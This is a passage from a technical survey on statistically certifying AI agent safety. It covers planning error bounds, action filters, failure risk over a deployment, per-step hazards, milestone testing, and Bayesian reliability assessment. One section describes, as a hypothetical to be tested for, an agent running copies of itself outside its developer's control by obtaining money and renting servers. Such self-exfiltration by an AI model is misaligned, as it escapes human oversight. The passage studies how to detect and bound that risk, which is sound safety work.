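d < ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8ΔU²).

Theorem 3 gives settings that achieve it. They depend on a quantity β, the largest error the planner can afford from any one source:

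β = (1 − γ)²ε/8 − √d·ΔU/(√8·(1 − γ)) − (1 − γ)γᵏΔU/8.

Here k is the number of future decisions that the proof follows in detail, and the designer can choose any k large enough to keep β positive. With L available actions, the following settings are enough:

- H ≥ ln(ΔU/β) / ln(1/γ)
- K ≥ (ΔU²/β²) · [(H − 1)·ln((H − 1)·L·ΔU²/β²) + ln(24k) + ln(1/δ)]
- C ≥ K·γ²/(1 − γ)²

The required n also depends on the welfare function.

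The proof compares each estimate in the tree with the true value of the action under the best possible policy. The two can differ because the planner uses answers from only n people instead of everyone, and averages the immediate reward over only K simulations and the later value over only C. The model's wrong probabilities distort both averages. The estimates from the level below also contain errors, and at the bottom of the tree the planner leaves out all later value.

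These errors accumulate in two ways. Inside the tree, errors at each level carry up to the level above, discounted by γ, so the total can reach 1/(1 − γ) times the error of a single level. The agent also relies on such estimates at every later decision, where it may overrate the action it takes and underrate the best one. This multiplies the possible loss by a further 2/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the welfare loss can therefore be 200 times the error of a single level. The planner can control four sources of error through n, K, C and H. The proof divides the tolerance equally among them, so at this γ each may contribute at most ε/800.

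Errors in the model add a third factor of 1/(1 − γ), because they distort estimates of long-run values, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) times a single day's utility. A divergence of d can shift an expected value by an amount proportional to √d, so solving for d squares the three factors and gives the sixth power in the condition. The proof's bound on the shift is twice as large as necessary, and the tighter standard bound would allow four times the divergence.

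The remaining task is to limit δ. Berdoz and Wattenhofer apply the union bound to all the estimates in the tree, so each estimate may fail only with a tiny probability. The number of samples that Hoeffding's inequality requires stays manageable because it grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks.

### The numbers in an example

Suppose utilities range from 0 to 1, there are two actions, γ is 0.9, δ is 0.05, and the designer accepts a loss of ε = 1. Discounted welfare can then be at most 10, and the model's divergence must be below 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ for every state and action.

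Even with a perfect model, the planner needs a great deal of computation. With k = 64, β is about 0.00124, H is 64, K is about 7.6 × 10⁸ and C is about 6.2 × 10¹⁰. Each simulated state from which the planner looks ahead leads to 2C, or about 1.2 × 10¹¹, further states. The tree for a single decision contains about 10⁷⁰⁸ simulated states, and the n people would have to rate nearly all of them.

The requirements vary greatly with the discount factor and less with the tolerance. The settings in this table again assume two actions, δ = 0.05 and a perfect model:

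| γ | ε | Divergence must be below | H | K | Simulated states per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 of a possible 2 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 | 2.5 million | 10⁵⁴ |
| 0.9 | 5 of a possible 10 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 49 | 18 million | 10⁴⁶² |
| 0.9 | 1 of a possible 10 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 760 million | 10⁷⁰⁸ |
| 0.99 | 10 of a possible 100 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | 896 | 1.5 trillion | About 10¹⁴⁷⁰⁰ |

By comparison, greater confidence requires almost no increase in K. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises K by 0.9%. Even that increase is unnecessary, because the formula gives a K so much larger than needed that the union bound already puts the planner's error probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰ in this example.

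Berdoz and Wattenhofer also prove a version with δ = 0, which needs a K of about 1.2 billion in the same example. The planner can still choose badly by chance, but a policy's expected welfare averages over the planner's own randomness, so a rare bad choice lowers expected welfare slightly instead of breaking the guarantee.

If an updated server fails with a probability of 1% a day, keeping the divergence below the limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ requires the model's figure to lie between about 0.995% and 1.005%. Measuring a 1% failure rate that precisely, with 95% confidence, takes about 15 million days of server operation. The optimistic model from earlier, with a failure rate of 0.1%, has a divergence of 0.014, which is more than 100,000 times the limit.

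A model that only just meets the divergence limit would be of little use, because its errors would use up the whole tolerance. If its divergence is a quarter of the limit, its errors use up half the tolerance, and the planner needs a K almost five times as large as with a perfect model.

### How much of this is unavoidable

All these figures are amounts that one proof shows to be sufficient. They are so large mostly because of the sparse sampling method itself. The original theorem by Kearns and colleagues assumes a perfect simulator and known rewards, and it still gives about 10⁸⁷⁰ for the same example.

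Kearns and colleagues also show that some exponential growth with the planning depth is unavoidable without further assumptions. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions 22 times in a row, and each of the 4.2 million sequences leads to a different final state. One of these states gives everyone a utility of 1 forever, and all the others give 0. With γ = 0.9, reaching that state is worth 0.9²¹ × 10 = 1.09, so an agent that misses it falls short by more than ε = 1. A planner with only a simulator has to check about 1.9 million final states to get even the first choice right with 95% reliability.

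So planners of this kind need at least millions of simulations, and 10⁷⁰⁸ are enough. Some kinds of extra knowledge don't help much. Even if the best attainable value is known to be a weighted sum of certain features of the state, the number of simulations needed can still grow exponentially with the depth or the number of features, whichever is smaller.

Other assumptions help more. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) compares planners for worlds where each action can lead to only a few states. With two actions and two possible next states for each, a tree of depth 64 has at most 4⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁸) different paths.

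Some later planners also concentrate on the promising parts of the tree. In the same setting, with γ = 0.9, TrailBlazer needs between about 96 and 9,100 times as many simulations when ε is halved, depending on how many actions are close to the best. For StOP, the factor can reach about 37,000. For SmoothCruiser it is only 16, but that guarantee covers only problems in which a smoothed average over the actions replaces the choice of the best one. Jonsson and colleagues consider all three too slow in practice, because StOP has to store whole policies and the other two make a huge number of recursive calls even in small problems. Their own planner, MDP-GapE, uses fewer simulations on actions that are clearly worse than the best one, but the number it needs in the worst case still grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

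*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) avoids the branching. At each depth, its planner draws a single pool of possible next states and uses it for every earlier state and every action. As in importance sampling, it weights each next state by its probability given the earlier state and action, divided by its probability of being drawn for the pool. The number of simulated states is the depth times the size of the pool. If the weights never exceed R, this number grows in proportion to R²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁷), ignoring logarithmic factors. For the example with ε = 1, the paper's constants give about 10¹³ states per decision if R is 10 and the model is perfect.

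The condition on the weights is hard to meet, because the pool has to overlap with the states each action might lead to. In the example with 4.2 million final states, each action leads to one state with certainty, so a pool spread evenly over the final states would need weights of 4.2 million. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman also work out the case where each step moves the state only a limited distance and the pool covers everything within reach. For a state described by D numbers, the computation needed for one decision then grows as the depth to the power 5 + 2D. This is polynomial in the depth, but at a depth of 64 and with 200 numbers it is more computation than the original tree needs. A description of a whole society would contain far more than 200 numbers, so the planner would need a pool that concentrates on plausible futures.

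In a simulated steering task, the planner drew about 14 million states per decision in less than a second and did at least as well as two tree-based planners. The experiments show that planning with shared states works in some control problems, but they don't provide a certificate, because they used about a million times fewer states than the 10¹³ in the example and took shortcuts that the theorem doesn't cover.

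A faster planner would not relax the limit on the model's divergence, because more simulation does not reduce the error from wrong probabilities. Berdoz and Wattenhofer expect building accurate models to remain the harder problem.

But their limit on divergence is not necessary either. Suppose a designer can try any action in any state of the real world and observe what happens. With S states and L actions, about SL/((1 − γ)³ε²) observations, ignoring constants and logarithms, are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, and every method needs at least that many in the worst case. For the server, with two states and two actions, this comes to about 4,000 observations at ε = 1, compared with 15 million days to meet the divergence limit for just one action.

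The designer can treat the observed frequencies as the world model and plan with it. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application* (2025) reports that this approach, called the certainty-equivalence method, needs only the minimum number of samples in some settings. The model would often fail Berdoz and Wattenhofer's test, because its divergence is infinite if even one rare outcome is missing from the data. It can still be good enough for planning, because errors in the model matter only if they change the expected value of the policy's actions. But a society has an astronomical number of states, and nobody can try every tax rate in every economic crisis.

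### A model that is wrong in one place

The theorem limits the largest divergence over all states and actions, so a model that is perfect in a million situations but badly wrong in one doesn't qualify. The condition is this strict because a single error can make a model useless.

*PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) gives the example of an agent on a grid with a reward behind a wall. The wall has one gate, and an attempt ends when the agent hits an obstacle. The agent's model is correct everywhere except at the gate, where it shows solid wall. In the model, no policy can reach the reward, so all policies look equally good. The agent has to try the wall section by section, just as it would without a model.

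In the numerical version in Jiang's proof, an agent has 1,000 options, of which 999 succeed half the time and one succeeds 60% of the time. A model that gives every option a 50% chance is wrong about only one. But finding the best option still takes on the order of 1,000/0.1² = 100,000 real attempts, as many as without the model. The model's divergence is 0.02 for the best option and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.00002, so the model would look excellent if judged by that average.

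An error can also do harm by making a bad action look good. A planner picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick actions that the model overestimates. If the model gives a ruinous policy the highest estimate, a planner that relies on the model will choose it, however accurate the rest of the model is.

Jiang also identifies a condition under which a few errors do little damage. The model must be optimistic, meaning that the value it predicts for its best policy is at least the value of the best policy in the real environment, and it must remain optimistic whichever of its errors are corrected. A model with both the real gate and an imaginary one satisfies the condition. Like the model with no gate, it has one error, but the agent only has to discover that the imaginary gate is blocked before it tries the real one. A model with only an imaginary gate is optimistic at first,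 but once the agent corrects that error, it is left with a model of a solid wall.

Under this condition, the agent can follow the model's best policy in the real world and compare the result with the model's prediction. If the result falls clearly short, the agent collects data while following the policy until it finds an error, corrects the model and plans again. The number of real attempts depends on the number of errors in the model, the number of steps in each attempt and the precision the designer wants, but not on the number of states. If the designer cannot edit the model, another version of the algorithm treats any situation the model gets wrong as the end of the attempt, so that the planner avoids it. This can rule out good policies that pass through such a situation.

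The designer has to alternate between collecting data and planning. Jiang proves that no algorithm can achieve the same saving, even with an optimistic model, if the designer collects all the data before consulting the model. This is a serious obstacle for an agent that governs a society, because following an optimistic model means making real mistakes to find out where the model is wrong. Berdoz and Wattenhofer rule out such exploration in their setting, so they must require accuracy in advance.

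### Filtering the actions of another agent

Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that anyone could use the PAA policy as the main tool for social decisions. Instead, they propose using its value estimates to restrict another agent, which could be a language model whose internal workings nobody understands. The aim is a safe policy, which only takes actions that keep an expected future welfare of at least ω attainable, with probability at least 1 − δ.

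Their Theorem 8 lets the agent take an action only if

Q̂ᴴ(s, a) ≥ γω + U_max + α,

where U_max is the highest possible utility and α is a margin for error. The value of an action under the best policy is its immediate reward plus γ times the best attainable welfare afterwards. Subtracting the reward shows whether the future is good enough. Since the filter doesn't know the exact reward, it subtracts the highest possible one, which makes an action with a lower reward look less safe than it is.

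The margin covers three kinds of error. For small divergences, its formula is

α = 2ΔU·√(d/2)/(1 − γ)² + (sampling error) + γᴴΔU/(1 − γ).

The first term accounts for the model's error, and the last accounts for the future beyond the planning depth. The sampling error shrinks as K, C and n grow. The theorem holds however poor the model is, because a worse model only increases α. But as α increases, the filter approves fewer actions.

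Suppose γ is 0.9 and utilities range from 0 to 1. The filter then adds 200·√(d/2) to the threshold to allow for error in the model, where d is the model's divergence. In the society of three people whose agent chooses between states A and B every day, with welfare measured by the geometric mean, always choosing B is worth 6.0, the best attainable value. Choosing A today and B from tomorrow is worth 0.545 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 5.95. At ω = 5, both choices are safe because a future worth 6.0 remains available after either one. With a perfect model and unlimited simulation, the threshold is 0.9 × 5 + 1 = 5.5, and the filter approves both. If the divergence is 0.00002 instead, the added term is 0.63, so the threshold rises to 6.13 and the filter rejects both.

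At higher divergences, the filter blocks every action in any society. No action can be worth more than 10, so at ω = 5 the filter blocks everything once the divergence exceeds about 0.001. Lowering ω to zero, a standard that every action meets, raises this limit only to about 0.004. For the optimistic server model, the model's term alone is 16.8, so a filter using this model would block every action.

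The filter tolerates much worse models than the PAA policy does. A limit of 0.001 is about 8,000 times the 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ that the policy needed at ε = 1. But with two actions, δ = 0.05, a perfect model and everyone consulted, the filter would still need more than 10¹⁰⁰ simulated states per decision before it could approve even an ideal action at ω = 5. With a smaller tree, it is still formally safe, but only because it blocks every action.

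When the filter blocks some actions, the agent has to redistribute their probability among the others. Let Π(s) be the total probability that the original agent gave to the approved actions. Each approved action should get its original probability divided by Π(s). If the agent chose three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the filter blocks the third, Π(s) is 0.8 and the new probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375. The published formula divides by 1 − Π(s) instead, which is evidently a mistake because it would give the first action a probability of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

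If no action passes, the agent stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out that society is then unlikely to be in a destructive state, because the filter approved the actions that led to the current state. But stopping can do harm. If the filter blocks both updating the server and waiting, nobody updates it, and its chance of going down each day is 5% instead of 1%. The theorem covers only the actions the agent takes, so somebody else has to be ready to take over when it stops.

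## How the length of a deployment raises the cost

A company that puts an agent to work for a year may care less about the failure rate per task than about whether the agent will cause a serious failure at any point in that year. If the agent handles T episodes and each fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

Let η be the largest chance of any failure that the company accepts over the whole deployment. For a deployment of length T, the failure rate p can then be at most 1 − (1 − η)^(1/T), or about η/T when η is small. A deployment ten times as long therefore requires about one-tenth the failure rate. The zero-failure rule requires about ln(1/δ)/p clean trials, so the number of trials grows in proportion to T.

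Suppose the agent will handle a million episodes and the company accepts a 1% chance of at least one failure. Then the probability of failure per episode, p, can be at most about 10⁻⁸, and certifying this with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes 298 million trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, that is about 5,700 years of agent time.

To keep the chance of any failure during the deployment to 1%, the tester needs 298 clean trials for every deployed episode. If the company accepts a 10% chance, the ratio falls to 28, and at 50% it is still more than four. A clean record exactly as long as the deployment shows only that the chance of at least one failure is at most 95%. Counting deployed episodes as tests doesn't help much. After n clean episodes, the record supports only about n/298 more at a 1% risk, and each new certificate uses up more of the allowed error probability δ.

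If the chance of failure in each of T episodes is at most p, the union bound limits the chance of at least one failure to T·p, even if the episodes are not independent. But the limit p must hold for every episode, including late ones, when the agent may have a long memory and its users may have changed their habits.

T should count safety-critical opportunities, as *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) does, rather than turns of dialogue. These are occasions on which the agent could break a safety rule. If the chance of a violation stays above some fixed level above zero at every opportunity, whatever happened before, a violation becomes almost certain in the long run. At a constant 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one violation is 63% after 1,000 opportunities and 99.3% after 5,000. The chance can stay low if the risk at each opportunity keeps falling fast enough. If that risk starts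 at 1 in 1,000 and halves every time, the chance of any violation never exceeds 0.2%.

### The hazard at each step

Within one long task, earlier steps affect later ones, so multiplying the steps' separate success rates can give the wrong chance that the whole task succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps whose outcomes depend on the same coin flip. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The true chance is 50% if both succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

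The right quantity is the hazard λₜ, the probability that step t fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. The chance of a run without a failure is

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T),

however the steps depend on each other. If the hazard is the same at every step, this becomes (1 − λ)ᵀ. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time then has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

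In practice, the hazard depends on what has already happened. The same paper cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent. With GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. With a constant hazard, it would have completed 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%.

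The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant hazard as the default assumption for AI agents, but later concluded from their success rates on tasks of different lengths that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data cannot establish whether it does, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose the hazard is always 10% per step in half of all tasks and always 1% in the other half. Although the hazard is constant within each task, across all tasks it falls from 5.5% at the first step to 1.5% at the 31st, because by then the agent has already failed at most of the hard tasks.

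Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. The model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple calculations, each using the previous result. The 48-step tasks began with the same 24 steps as the 24-step tasks. In 800 runs of each, the model got the first 24 steps right 697 times in the short version and 573 times in the long one.

In a replication, when the task ended at step 24, the model failed during steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of the runs that had been correct through step 18. When the task continued to step 48, the model failed during those same six steps in 13.4% of such runs. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These are arithmetic errors, not safety violations, but they show that a tester can't assume that hazards measured in short trials also hold in long tasks.

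Measuring the hazard late in a task takes many runs because few get that far without an error. With a hazard of 5% per step, only about 77 of 1,000 runs reach step 51.

A certificate also needs a bound on the hazard from every safe state, not just an average hazard. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, study conversations in which an attacker can adapt each message to the last answer. If the model stays safe on the next turn with probability at least 0.95 from every safe state, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least 0.95ᵏ. That is about 60% for 10 turns, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50. A 90% guarantee covers at most two turns. No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions, because a model that is independently safe on each turn with probability exactly 0.95 stays safe for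 k turns with probability exactly 0.95ᵏ.

### What a failed attempt erases

An agent must complete several steps to cause some harms. An agent that wants to run copies of itself outside its developer's control, for example, might have to obtain money, rent a server, install the software and start it. Agents rarely complete every step of such a task, so the tester divides it into k milestones, prepares a starting state just before each one, and runs the agent several times from each state.

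Suppose the agent fails every time. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what this record implies for a deployment in which the agent can make B attempts, counting each attempt at a single milestone. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, which the paper calls full reset. To complete the task, the agent must then succeed k times in a row. A run of k consecutive attempts can start at B − k + 1 different points. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, each such run consists entirely of successes with probability pᵏ. By the union bound, the chance of completing the task is at most (B − k + 1)·pᵏ, or about

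B·pᵏ.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it only needs k successes anywhere among its B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so the chance is about

(B·p)ᵏ/k!.

Both approximations hold when the result is small, but the second also requires that B·p is small and B is much larger than k. With four milestones, p = 0.001 and B = 100, the agent completes the task with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion under full reset and about 4 in a million if it keeps its progress. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk under full reset and multiplies the risk by about 16 if the agent keeps its progress.

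Many real tasks lie between these extremes. For example, a saved file might protect the first two milestones, so that a later failure sends the agent back only to the third. Let a be the number of segments into which checkpoints divide the task. If each segment is unlikely to be completed within B attempts, the risk is about Bᵃ·pᵏ/a!. Full reset corresponds to a = 1, and keeping all progress corresponds to a = k.

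### How far ten failed runs go

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to test results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. Two early Gemini models each failed all ten unguided runs at every one of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". Suppose the tester wants to certify, with δ = 0.025, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in deployment.

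Limiting each milestone's success rate separately gives too weak a bound. With a quarter of δ for each milestone, ten failed runs show only that its success rate is below 40%, and 0.4⁴ is more than 2%. Considering all 40 runs together gives a tighter bound, because the agent is dangerous only if it can pass all four milestones, and such an agent would be unlikely to fail every run. If the success rate were p at every milestone, all 40 runs would fail with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰, which equals 0.025 at p = 0.088. Equal rates also give the largest product of the four success rates that is compatible with the record, so under full reset the risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation of the exact risk extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record covers only 10 attempts.

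The table shows how these limits depend on the test, still with δ = 0.025:

| Milestones | Failed runs at each | Accepted risk | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1% | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 1% | 37,061 | 37 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |

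With four milestones, increasing the runs at each from ten to twenty covers about 14 times as many attempts under full reset, but only 1.9 times as many if the agent keeps its progress.

When the accepted risk η is small, the total number of failed runs needed is about

ln(1/δ) · (B/η)^(1/k) under full reset, and

ln(1/δ) · B/(k!·η)^(1/k) if the agent keeps its progress.

With a single milestone, both formulas reduce to the rule for a single failure, and the number of runs grows in proportion to B/η. With k > 1 milestones and full reset, the number grows only as the k-th root of B, so long deployments need far fewer runs to certify. If the agent keeps its progress, the number still grows in proportion to B. Covering a million attempts at a risk of 1 in 10,000, with four milestones and δ = 0.025, takes about 1,200 failed runs under full reset and 16 million with progress kept, compared with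 37 billion for a single milestone.

These numbers are close to the minimum possible. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the risk becomes small, no valid test can use substantially fewer runs on average to certify an agent with no ability at all.

### Where to spend the tests

The tester should run about the same number of tests at every milestone if there are no checkpoints or if the agent keeps all its progress, but when checkpoints save only part of that progress, some milestones may need hardly any. Suppose a checkpoint separates three hard milestones from a fourth, and the agent passes each with probability 0.01. It needs about 1/0.01³, or a million, attempts to pass the three in a row, but only about 100 to pass the fourth. A deployment of 10,000 attempts is almost certainly long enough to pass the fourth, so testing it further would barely improve the estimate of the total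 risk. The tester should divide nearly all the tests equally among the other three.

In practice the tester doesn't know p, so uses the value at which the total risk would just reach the accepted level. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when the risk is small, any test that needs close to the minimum number of runs must divide them this way. A milestone between the two extremes needs a smaller share. If the deployment allows twice as many attempts as the fourth milestone takes on average, that milestone should get about half as many tests as each of the others.

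The tester must choose the milestones and the number of runs before seeing any results. Dropping a milestone because the agent passed it would invalidate δ. Under this rule, the tester cannot issue a certificate if the agent passes even one milestone in testing.

Scripted steps that always succeed can also reduce the number of failed runs, because the agent uses up attempts on them each time it starts again. In an example with six steps, three of them certain to succeed, accounting for this reduces the number from 78 to 63 for a deployment of 100 attempts.

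### When prepared tests mislead

All these certificates assume that the success rate measured from a prepared state is an upper limit on the agent's chance of reaching that milestone in deployment, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and their test does not check it.

Multiplying an agent's pass rates at separate milestones gives the wrong chance of passing them all if the attempts have a common cause. Suppose 10% of deployments give the agent a leaked password that makes every attempt succeed, and every attempt fails without it. If each test starts from a fresh deployment, the agent passes each of two milestones 10% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance that it passes both in a single deployment with one attempt at each, but the true chance is 10% because the same password works for both. More tests at each milestone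 would measure the 10% more precisely but wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The assumption can also fail if the agent learns from its attempts, or if a state it reaches on its own contains useful information that the prepared state lacks. Zhao's results suggest that long tasks can make steps harder, which would make the certificate more conservative here, but the difference could also go the other way. The agent might also find a route that skips a milestone, which the model assumes can't happen. A tester can check for these problems by running some complete attempts from the beginning, although these succeed too rarely to replace the milestone tests.

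### Predicting the first unsafe response

A tester can estimate how long a model will remain safe instead of bounding its chance of failure over a fixed deployment. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) defines the time to unsafe sampling as the number of responses a language model gives to a prompt until the first unsafe one. If each response independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the average time is 10,000 responses. The definition also works when responses depend on earlier ones and the chance of an unsafe response changes.

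The method gives each new prompt a lower bound on this number. For a target of 90%, it has four steps:

1. Train a model on one set of prompts to predict the number of responses within which each prompt has, say, a 10% chance of producing an unsafe one.
2. Take a separate set of calibration prompts. For each, decide at random whether to draw responses up to a predicted number or none at all. Prompts that need fewer responses get a higher chance of selection, which makes better use of a fixed budget.
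3. Estimate how often an unsafe response comes before the predicted bound. A prompt that had a 50% chance of selection counts twice, to make up for similar prompts that were left out.
4. Choose the highest prediction level at which this estimated miss rate remains at or below 10%.

A prompt counts as a success if it produces no unsafe response before its bound, so the tester doesn't need to wait to find out when it would first fail.

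The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the bounds hold for at least

90% − √((2w² + 5)·ln(1/δ)/n)

of new prompts, where n is the number of calibration prompts and w is the largest weight in step 3. It holds however inaccurate the prediction model is, but a poor model gives less useful bounds.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 half-sentences for a small Llama model to complete, using an automatic classifier to identify toxic completions. With about 19,900 calibration prompts and a largest weight of 2, the formula guarantees 85.6% coverage at δ = 0.05. In the experiment, coverage was close to the 90% target at every budget. A simpler way of distributing the responses gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious in this experiment but fell short of 90% coverage on simulated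 data.

The bounds grew with the budget but could not exceed the cap on the predicted numbers. With a largest weight of 2, that cap was twice the average number of responses budgeted per calibration prompt. This method therefore can't certify a million safe responses to a prompt from only a few hundred responses per calibration prompt.

Coverage is also an average over prompts. If a tenth of prompts are dangerous, the bound can fail for all of them and still meet a 90% guarantee, provided it holds for the rest. Users who select only the prompts with the longest bounds cannot expect 90% coverage among them. The guarantee depends on future prompts coming from the same population as the calibration prompts, and it covers only what the classifier recognises as unsafe.

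Even when these assumptions hold, 90% coverage leaves a large total risk. If users draw responses to each of 1,000 new prompts and stop just before that prompt's bound, up to about 100 of the prompts will, on average, have produced an unsafe response.

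## What prior knowledge saves

Showing that a refund agent fails in at most 1 of 1,000 tasks takes 2,995 failure-free trials at δ = 0.05, whether the agent is an untried prototype or the latest in a line of reliable products. A tester who uses prior knowledge can sometimes run far fewer trials, but only by relying on an assumption that the trials do not test. In the extreme case of Brown and colleagues' questions about reward weights, a few answers were enough if the agent was rational.

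### Updating on a clean record

Suppose the tester knows that the agent is either sound, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, or faulty, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A sound agent is slightly more likely to pass any given trial. By Bayes' theorem, after m clean trials

odds that the agent is sound = prior odds × (0.99999/0.999)ᵐ.

A tester who starts out 90% sure (odds of 9 to 1) needs 755 clean trials to reach 95% (19 to 1). One who starts out 10% sure needs 5,191. One who starts at about 49% needs 2,995, the same number as without a prior, so in this example a prior saves trials only if it is higher than that.

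The 95% here is the probability that this particular agent is sound, not 1 − δ, and it is only as reliable as the prior.

A uniform prior, which makes every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, is a common way to express ignorance. With this prior, certification takes 2,994 clean trials, one fewer than under the rule without a prior. But the prior isn't neutral, because it makes agents that are hard to catch rare. It gives only a 0.9% chance that the failure rate is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and a 99% chance that it is higher, which a few hundred clean trials would practically rule out.

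### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids such hidden assumptions. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below some design goal. Infinitely many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

For a clean record, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the goal, because an even better agent would be more likely to produce that record. It puts the other 10% just above the target, because a much worse agent would probably have failed already. This is the prior from the refund example, so 755 trials are enough for anyone who is 90% sure that the agent meets a goal of 1 in 100,000, whatever else they believe. A looser goal of 1 in 10,000 raises the number to about 830. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao,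 Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example for vehicles with modest safety requirements. No clean record, however long, supports a claim stricter than the goal.

The method matters most where failures are too rare to observe. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Matching that rate with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death, by the classical calculation that Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used. They concluded that existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, repeated the calculation for an assessor who already has some confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Their theorem also gives the miles needed if one death occurs:

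| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles with no deaths | Miles with one death |
|---|---|---|
| No prior used | 275 million | 435 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 10% | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

The strong belief cuts the distance by three-quarters if nobody dies, but one death makes it more than 20 times as long. This is because "100 times safer" also covers a car that is millions of times safer, which would almost never kill anyone. After a death, the worst prior puts the 90% on such a car, so the death becomes strong evidence for the bad car. An assessor who could also justify believing that the car isn't millions of times safer would need fewer miles.

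Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million autonomous miles by September 2026, according to the Electrek report behind Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is close to the classical figure, but that figure applies only if none of those miles involved a death and the car's failure rate stayed the same throughout. Ordinary crashes are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, the robotaxis had about 64 crashes over the full distance, while human drivers would have had about 203 and caused about half a death on average.

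### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Developers change their systems often, and the assessor's prior belief can also determine how much of the old version's record counts towards certifying the new one. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles and version B replaces it. If the assessor is certain that B is at least as safe as A, B needs no further testing. Zhao and colleagues calculate that B needs about 19 million miles of its own if the assessor is 99% confident of this, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident.

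The last figure is more than twice what A needed, because the assessor had 90% confidence that A met the design goal but has only the weaker belief that B is no worse than A. A very long clean record for A can even make B harder to certify, because it suggests that A is extraordinarily safe, and B might then be worse than A and still miss the target.

### When clean trials lower confidence

All of this assumes that trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) also lets the assessor doubt this assumption. In its model, the chance of failure can depend on whether the previous trial failed. At one extreme, every trial repeats the outcome of the first, so a faulty agent that passes the first trial passes all of them, and a million clean trials provide no more evidence than one. In practice, this could happen if the test tasks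 are all too easy or the program that scores them misses failures.

Applied to the refund agent, with a goal of 1 in 100,000 and a target of 1 in 1,000, their worst-case formula gives these levels of confidence:

| Clean trials | 90% prior confidence, independence certain | 90% prior confidence, 1% doubt about independence | 10% prior confidence, 1% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
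| 1,000 | 96.0% | 95.4% | 22.7% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 98.8% | 90.0% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |

In the last two columns, confidence rises and then collapses, because a long enough perfect record is better explained by a test that cannot detect failures. An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks should have failed about ten times in a million trials, but such a test would record no failures.

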